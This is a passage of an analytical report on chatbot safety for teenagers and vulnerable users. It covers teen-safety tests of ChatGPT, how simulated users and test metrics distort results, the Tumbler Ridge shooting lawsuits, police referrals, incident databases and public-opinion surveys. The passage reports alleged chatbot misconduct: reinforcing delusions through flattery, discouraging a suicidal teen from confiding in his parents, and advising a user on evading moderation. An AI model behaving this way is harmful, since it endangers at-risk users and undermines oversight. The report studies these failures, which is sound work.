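OpenAI disputes this, saying that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). An OpenAI representative told Tech Times UK that linking two accounts can take several hours because the company checks that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts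 are linked.

The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI says are necessary, and some for less. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many were in each group. If six had been linked long enough, for instance, six missing alerts would still be compatible with a system that catches up to 39% of such cases. The new accounts were also free while the older one was paid, so history was not the only difference between them. A tester could settle the question by linking a set of identical accounts, waiting a day, giving half of them a few weeks of sensitive conversations and then staging the same crisis on all of them.

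OpenAI's objection doesn't affect the test of what ChatGPT itself tells a teenager in trouble. The testers used 13-year-olds' accounts to send 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, before and after the launch.

| Share of replies | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| – suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| – depression | 63% | 3% |
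| – psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| – substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals comes from the 74% in this table. Nearly all replies told the teenager to talk to an adult, so many of those without a crisis referral must have done so too. The institute's clinical reviewers also judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, restrictive diets or romantic role-play. But only 13% of replies to these prompts asked a question after the launch. Before it, almost every reply had asked at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

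The testers also checked whether OpenAI's age prediction would recognise a child using an adult's account. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts talked about middle school and sometimes said that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account was moved to the teenage version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but a 13-year-old could have many conversations during a two-week wait.

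Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News. The rating shows no sign of leniency, however. A more serious weakness is that the institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed.

### The app, the API and the date of the test

SAFE-Teen used APIs, so its results describe the models that developers can buy, not the Gemini or ChatGPT apps. An app may add its own system prompt, send sensitive chats to a different model or run a classifier alongside the conversation. These additions don't always make the app safer.

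*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT app with the API. A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. For half of them, research assistants copied every message by hand into ChatGPT and pasted the reply back. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did worse. Testers can't apply a standard correction to API results without knowing which way the app differs.

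Results also depend on when the test is run. In August 2025, a test found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 opening prompts on the same API model in October, they found roughly ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour. With only 14 conversations in each test, the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal this large suggests that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Common Sense Media's comparison has a related problem. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the testers couldn't separate the effect of such an update from that of the teenage version.

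### How real the simulated users are

Before the main test, four clinicians rated how realistically GPT-5.6 Terra played a teenager. Of their 12 ratings, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". No teenagers took part in the check.

Judging simulated conversations one at a time can also miss a lack of variety among them. Each simulated teenager may be believable even when a thousand of them are far more alike than a thousand real teenagers. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing whole sets of simulated and real conversations on the same tasks, and applies this method to 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use. The simulated users did not reproduce some of the ways real people behave in particular areas.

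Studies of customer-service tasks suggest that simulated users can distort test results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 models playing users. The models were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the AI agents under test look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

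SAFE-Teen avoids some of this by telling its simulated teenager to refuse help or push back. But nobody has shown how often real teenagers do either, and a 9-point error would be nearly as large as the effect of pushback. The comparisons between branches are more reliable than the absolute rates, because both branches use the same simulated teenager.

### Why a test can find 43% and a company 0.02%

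Clinicians wrote the SAFE-Teen scenarios because they are difficult and important. Most real conversations, even with teenagers, are about homework, games or what to wear. The failure rate in all conversations depends on how often a difficult situation comes up:

failures per conversation = share of conversations with the situation × failure rate in that situation

In a hypothetical example, a company looks at a million conversations with teenagers. The teenager shows signs of a crisis in 1,000 of them, and the chat model responds badly in 200 of those. An outside team tests the same model on 100 crisis scenarios, each in nine versions, and counts a scenario as failed if the model fails any version.

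| What is counted | Total | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios, by their worst version | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| Test conversations, one by one | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Real conversations with signs of a crisis | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All real conversations | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |

Every row is correct and describes the same model behavior. The company could truthfully say that 99.98% of conversations were free of this failure, and the testers that the model failed 43% of their scenarios. A parent whose child is at risk should care most about the 20%. A regulator who wants to know how many teenagers are affected needs the figure of 200, and would also have to ask how many failures the company's detector missed.

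The two sides may also count different things. SAFE-Teen counts it as a failure if the model doesn't ask about injuries after self-harm, whereas many of OpenAI's categories count only harmful things the model says or does. A harmless but unhelpful reply could therefore count as a failure in SAFE-Teen but not in those categories.

Turning a test result into a real-world rate is difficult even with access to the logs. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues measured how earlier models' scores on hard prompts corresponded to their real failure rates, then used that relationship to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a better estimate in six of the nine categories they could compare. Outsiders can't attempt the conversion because they don't have the real rates for the earlier models.

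The same arithmetic may explain an unresolved disagreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media. The testers found that ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the launch, but OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 in the same period. If 100 real conversations were about depression and 900 were about drugs or alcohol, then at the rates the testers measured, replies naming a hotline would have risen from 99 to 525, even though almost none of the depressed teenagers would still have got one. The increase may also have come from more teenagers using ChatGPT when school started. OpenAI gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether either explanation is right.

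## Incidents, lawsuits and incident databases

Unlike a test with a simulated teenager, an incident involves what a real person did after the conversation. If it leads to a lawsuit, the chat logs and some of the company's internal decisions may become public. One case can therefore reveal much more detail than any failure rate, but it is also easy to read too much into it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

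On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured dozens of others and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software flagged the account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI checks for banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public.

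O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the more flexible referral criteria it now uses. She also wrote that outside experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. Her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), the minister soon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

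That spring, Sam Altman wrote in a letter to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the banned account. In court, however, the company argues that it had no legal duty to do so. Victims' families had filed seven suits in California by September, when witnesses filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province itself sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

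OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argued that the witnesses and records were there and that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health care and gun laws. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

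On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had argued that ChatGPT played a role like a psychotherapist's for some users, and that OpenAI was therefore comparable to a psychotherapist, who must protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Even if the judge accepts this argument for what ChatGPT wrote, it is harder to see how the First Amendment would cover a decision by staff not to call the police.

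| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI admits this |
| The shooter opened a second account | OpenAI admits this |
| Two reviewers thought the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities | The plaintiffs allege this; OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold |
| ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation | The magazine *Mother Jones* reported this; OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively |
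| Updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get | The plaintiffs allege this; OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police | OpenAI denies this, and its motion to dismiss is pending |

The claim about the two reviewers may matter most. If it is true, better detection would not have helped, because the software and the reviewers both detected the danger. The failure would then lie in the threshold or with whoever overruled them.

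### Arrests after a referral

In June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a man on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. Bezerra (2026), in *FBI emite alerta e Polícia Civil prende pai*, reported that the police acted on an FBI alert based on his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had made the original referral.

The police say the 36-year-old man wrote to ChatGPT for about two months about killing his son, attacking other people and ending his own life (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). They believe he also discussed attacks on schools, churches and police officers. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes some of the messages. In one, he says he likes seeing another person suffer. In another, he says he offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the person refused because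 the victim would be a child.

The second message is more useful as evidence than the first, which describes a feeling that investigators can hardly verify. The second describes an event involving another person, whom the police could try to find. If that person exists and confirms the offer, the case no longer depends on what the man typed into a chatbot.

Diniz also reports that specialists questioned the limits of this kind of evidence and stressed that the whole conversation needs to be examined. Both quoted messages are the man's own. If a court received only his half of the chat, his lawyer could fairly object that nobody could tell what ChatGPT had asked him, whether it had encouraged him, or whether they had been writing fiction. The missing half might also show a safety failure by ChatGPT, so OpenAI has a conflict of interest when it decides how much of a conversation to hand over.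 A rule that every referral must include the model's replies would remove that conflict.

An arrest also doesn't prove that the referral prevented a killing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on the case, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), credits the alert with preventing potential harm. But we can't know whether the man would have killed his son if he hadn't been arrested, and the same problem applies to any referral that leads to an early arrest.

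Other referrals have reached different stages of the legal process. A Florida man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and his penalties included eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In October, Brazil's federal police sent the Justice Ministry material from OpenAI about death threats against President Lula so that the ministry could decide whether to open inquiries (Jornal de Brasília's *OpenAI alerta PF sobre ameaças de morte a Lula no ChatGPT* (2026)). Of the three cases, the Florida sentence is the strongest evidence that a referral was justified.

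Known cases are a poor sample of all referral decisions. The public usually learns of a missed referral only after an attack, and of a needless one only if the person who was referred complains.

### Two suits over teenagers' deaths

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these suits to attract wide attention. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company negligently designed a product that drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a fictional character, and that the company failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide.

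The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including product-liability claims about the app's design. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle this and other families' suits, so no jury will decide that question in this case.

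In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his chats and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They later alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules for such conversations in the year before his death.

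OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It answered in November 2025 that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Most of the two sides' claims are compatible, since a model can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion.

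Other companies face similar claims. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had convinced his 36-year-old son to die by suicide (Angelo, 2026, *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*). In December 2026 it was still a major open question whether chatbot makers owe a duty of care to their users or to people those users may harm, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

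### What a chat log can show

Company statistics can show a court how often a model gives bad answers, while a full log shows what it wrote to one person, in what order, and what that person wrote next. The log can also show whether the model's replies became worse over several months, or whether it changed its answer after the user claimed to be writing fiction. Together with internal records, it can show what the company knew and when. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of Raine's messages, a count for a single user that has no equivalent in OpenAI's published percentages.

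This is partly why the parties in the Tumbler Ridge cases fought over whether to publish the logs. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she sees ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as a central issue. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The judge allowed redactions of weapons guidance and the names of living people. The complete logs remain sealed while the parties work out what else to withhold.

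A fuller version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on December 7. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals don't show how many harmful answers she received. If she had made 2,000 dangerous requests, for instance, 1,800 refusals would leave 200 that ChatGPT did not refuse. The refusals also show how often she kept asking, which could help the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have noticed the second account.

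OpenAI also says the shooter complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safe completions, the partial answers that replaced many outright refusals. It says she planned to use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the new training may have worked as intended on ChatGPT without making anyone safer, because she could have continued elsewhere. One company's logs can't show whether she did, and they don't cover her family, school, medical care or anything else offline.

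### Why a case does not establish a cause

Showing that a chatbot caused a death requires showing that the person would otherwise have lived. A death soon after a chat is weak evidence on its own, because so many people use chatbots. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 108,000 suicides a year, or some 2,100 a week, even if the model had no effect. Many of these people would leave recent chats, some of them about suicide, because people in despair write about it.

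Even a small effect could matter. On the same figures, if ChatGPT raised this risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. A collection of tragic cases would not reveal either effect. People whom a chatbot helped to stay alive have no reason to sue, so court records consist almost entirely of cases alleging harm.

Suppose that among users who received harmful replies, 1,000 would have died anyway, and the replies raised the number to 1,500. The share of deaths due to the replies is

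(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

The replies caused 500 of the 1,500 deaths, but the figure doesn't show which 500. An American civil court generally asks whether something more likely than not caused the harm. On the statistics alone, there would be only a one-in-three chance that the replies caused any particular death, so all 1,500 families could lose even though a third of them had a just claim. The replies would have to more than double the risk before the statistics alone could meet the court's standard for any single family.

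A chat log can improve the evidence in a particular case. If a user wrote that they had decided to tell a parent, received replies from the model arguing against it, and then wrote that they had changed their mind, the probability of causation would be much higher than one in three. It would be lower if the user had described a fixed plan before opening the app. Even a damning log leaves some doubt about what the user would have done without the model.

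A company can also be at fault without having caused the death. Encouraging a suicidal child to keep secrets from their parents is a safety failure whether or not the child dies, and a developer should fix it without waiting for proof that it caused a death.

### How incident databases count

Incident databases collect such cases, mostly from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compare two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They searched each database for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

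| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where reports come from | submissions from contributors | groups of articles from a news service |
| What decides whether an event counts | human editors | language models |
| Total size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" |
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Separate real cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
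| Separate real cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

The OECD's count is much higher than its number of real cases, partly because its software groups articles only within a moving four-day window. If a newspaper reports a death in April, the family sues in August and the company responds in November, the same death can become three entries. The monitor also picks up articles that discuss the dangers of chatbots without describing a particular event.

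Human editors avoid much of this duplication. The AI Incident Database lists O'Leary's letter under a single Tumbler Ridge incident, which has "Allegedly" in its title. But 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. Only six of its twelve matches for 2025 were individual cases. Three others were safety tests, and three were stories about wider patterns, including OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The researchers' software put the total number of people harmed across all twelve at between 10,014 and 110,025.

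An entry may also present an unproven claim as fact. The OECD entry *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) says that ChatGPT's affirmation of a man's paranoid beliefs contributed indirectly to two deaths, which a court would have to decide. The monitor also lists the Florida referral, although its entry, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), says that ChatGPT plausibly prevented harm. A simple count of entries would include this case in the total of incidents involving chatbots.

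Both databases miss most of what happens. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and report it, and the database must find the report and accept it. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would appear. If journalists and lawyers began to look for chatbot logs after every suicide, so that every case passed the second filter, the count would double even if the number of deaths stayed the same. Sudden deaths of English-speaking users are much more likely to pass all six filters than slow harms to people elsewhere.

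### From 8 entries to 77

The number of matching entries rose nearly tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but this overstates the increase in harm. The entries describe one real case in 2024 and three in 2025. Entries per case also rose about 3.2 times, from 8 to about 26, because each case received more coverage and there were more general articles. Multiplied together, the two increases account for the whole rise (3 × 3.2 ≈ 9.6), so they contributed about equally.

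Growth in use could explain the rest. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm also tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. If the risk per conversation stayed the same, we would expect three cases in 2025 for every one in 2024.

But four cases are too few to show that the risk stayed the same. Given four cases in total, the chance of a one-to-three split is 42% if the risk per conversation did not change, 36% if it doubled and 35% if it halved. The count is therefore compatible with the risk having doubled or halved. The AI Incident Database lists twice as many real cases for 2025, so the OECD's count of three is certainly incomplete.

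For a better estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for users with signs of suicidal planning, and then by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. They estimated 2.4 million conversations with a bad reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That total rose by about 70%, while the share of conversations with these at-risk users that included a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%.

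The direction of that result is more believable than the numbers. The shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests and are probably far too high for ordinary use. The 0.15% comes from a single measurement in October 2025, which the researchers applied to both years and to every company's chatbot. Character.AI is more popular with teenagers and its characters are designed to be engaging, so it could have become more dangerous while the average improved. The researchers' model gives a 59% chance that use grew while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both grew. The data don't support any classification for the remaining 32%.

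Press attention and user growth are enough to explain the jump from 8 to 77, so the jump is not evidence that chatbots became more dangerous per conversation. The total number of people harmed may still have risen, because a safer model can harm more people than its predecessor if it has three times as many vulnerable users.

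## Surveys of what the public expects

Incident databases include only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. With a survey, researchers can put the same question to a cross-section of the public, including people who have never used a chat model. But most poll questions are about "AI", and respondents may be thinking of job losses, data centres or weapons rather than ChatGPT.

### Too fast, by almost any wording

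AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

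AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. For a simple random sample of that size it would be smaller:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,140) ≈ 2.1 points

Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, which makes the results less precise. AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews are about as precise as 1,140 from a simple random sample. That is precise enough for a result of 64%, but the margin of error doesn't include errors caused by the wording of the question.

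Other polls suggest that wording has little effect on the share of people who say "too quickly". Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 63% gave that answer (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and about 60% in a Fox News poll of registered voters. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Only 2% of Pew's respondents said "too slowly" and 19% "about the right pace", both well below AP-NORC's figures. People without a firm view seem to pick one of the milder answers when they have to choose, though opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the two polls.

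### What a middle answer does to the majority

Wording matters more when surveys ask whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five US surveys. The table also includes Gallup's negative share, as reported by Semafor, and the exact question from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

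| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | nearly 40% more harm than good | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 42% negative for the country over ten years | 17% positive |
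| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" |

Every survey found more negative than positive views of AI, but the ratio was nearly six to one in Pew's and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, while nearly all of Quinnipiac's respondents took a side. Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times Pew's, but its negative share was only three points higher. The six-to-one ratio therefore partly reflects the answer options Pew offered.

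Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. YouGov also relies on people who sign up, so its results deserve a little less weight than the five in the table.

I would also be careful with the most alarming number in Roser's article. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of people said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe this risk exists. But a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely, and the question mentions the danger but no opposing view.

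### Where people are hopeful

The balance of opinion is different outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about products that use AI and more likely to think these products bring more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey that found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

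Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so one person can report both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 52% were excited and 53% nervous in an earlier wave. Those shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% of people must have felt both, and as many as 52% could have. Ipsos says that in 2026 the excited people and the nervous people were often the same. Pew's question makes people weigh one feeling against the other, so it would put many of them in the middle.

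Surveys conflict on whether people in countries with heavier AI use are more worried about it, so differences between countries don't reliably show how use affects opinion. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in emerging economies reported both more use and more trust. The surveys cover different countries and may count use differently. Online samples in poorer countries also tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers, who may be more hopeful than the rest of the population.

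### Useful to me, bad for society

People answer more positively about chatbots than about AI's effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, that is about 61% and 10% of users. But only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

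The two results come from the same respondents. If 30% say chatbots make them more productive and only 16% expect AI to be good for society, then at least 14% of adults, nearly half of those who say they are more productive, find chatbots useful without expecting AI to benefit society. People can therefore have a low opinion of AI in general and still value the product.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that AI use was rising while trust remained low. The pollsters asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, with options from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever". Low trust on this question isn't necessarily bad news, because a user who picks "only some of the time" and checks important answers is behaving sensibly. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures instead whether people trust a named AI brand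 "to do the right thing". Someone could trust ChatGPT's recipes and distrust OpenAI, or the reverse. People also seem to expect answers free of advertisers' influence. Across its 32 countries, Ipsos found that 46% would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

### Health, loneliness and teenagers

Gottfried and colleagues report that by February 2026, a fifth of American adults had used a chatbot for medical advice, a tenth for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five got emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

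Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June survey that asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support. More adults said hurt than help for loneliness (39% to 19%), depression (36% to 17%) and stress (29% to 22%). Pew describes young adults as largely pessimistic, but the loneliness figures allow a milder reading.

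| Age | Hurt (%) | Help (%) | Not sure (%) | "Hurt" among those who chose hurt or help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49 | 23 | 15 | 68 |
| 30–49 | 40 | 23 | 25 | 63 |
| 50–64 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 65 |
| 65 and over | 32 | 11 | 40 | 74 |

Young adults were the most likely to say "hurt", but they were also twice as likely as the oldest group to say "help". The age groups differed mostly in how many people had an opinion. Among those who did, the over-65s were the most negative. The question also asks about other people who use chatbots for support, and the answers don't measure whether chatbots help lonely people.

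Companies' parental controls depend on parents knowing about their children's chatbot use, but many don't. In a Pew survey from the fall of 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* reports that more than a quarter of parents weren't sure and 18% said no, so much of the gap comes from uncertainty rather than false confidence. About 12% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with that, while 79% were comfortable with their teenager using one to look up information.

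### Privacy, and who should be told

That 18% is some of the closest evidence on whether parents would want an alert, but it far from settles the question, because a parent may dislike the idea of a child confiding in ChatGPT and still object to a company deciding when to reveal what the child wrote. Direct polling on alerts to parents, or on police referrals, is hard to find.

Such a poll would also be easy to slant through its wording. Most people would probably agree that a company should tell the police if a user threatens to kill someone. Fewer might agree if the question added that, to find that user, software would search everyone's conversations and staff would read those of many harmless people. A fair survey would mention these false alarms and ask separately about threats to others, suicide and teenagers.

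The available survey questions on privacy are too broad to show whether people think a human being may read their chats. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Internationally, 47% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, compared with only 37% in Britain, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). These answers show widespread suspicion, but someone who worries about hackers may never have considered that OpenAI's paid reviewers might read their chats.

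People who write about their own trouble with chatbots seldom make privacy their main subject. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about chatbot addiction and the other about the dangers of AI. Twenty posts, under 2% of those in the breakdown, were mainly about privacy and control of data, while about 39% were about dependence, recovery and related struggles. Some of that difference is due to the forums' subjects. The study also gave each post only one main theme, so it would not count worries about privacy mentioned in passing.

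Americans have little faith in either companies or the government to manage AI. About six in ten told Pew they were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Yet 65% told Annenberg that the government had done too little. People who don't trust the government to write rules may still want more of them if the alternative is to leave the matter to the companies.

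### Does using it change people's minds?

In March 2026, 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to harm society, compared with 47% of all adults, according to YouGov. Using AI may reassure people, or those who dislike it may avoid it. But adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older people do, are also more negative about AI. Pew found that 48% of them thought it would be bad for society, compared with 37% of those over 50.

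Pew's yearly figures show how opinion has changed as use has spread. The last column comes from a separate question, whose wording changed in 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | Has used ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
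| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

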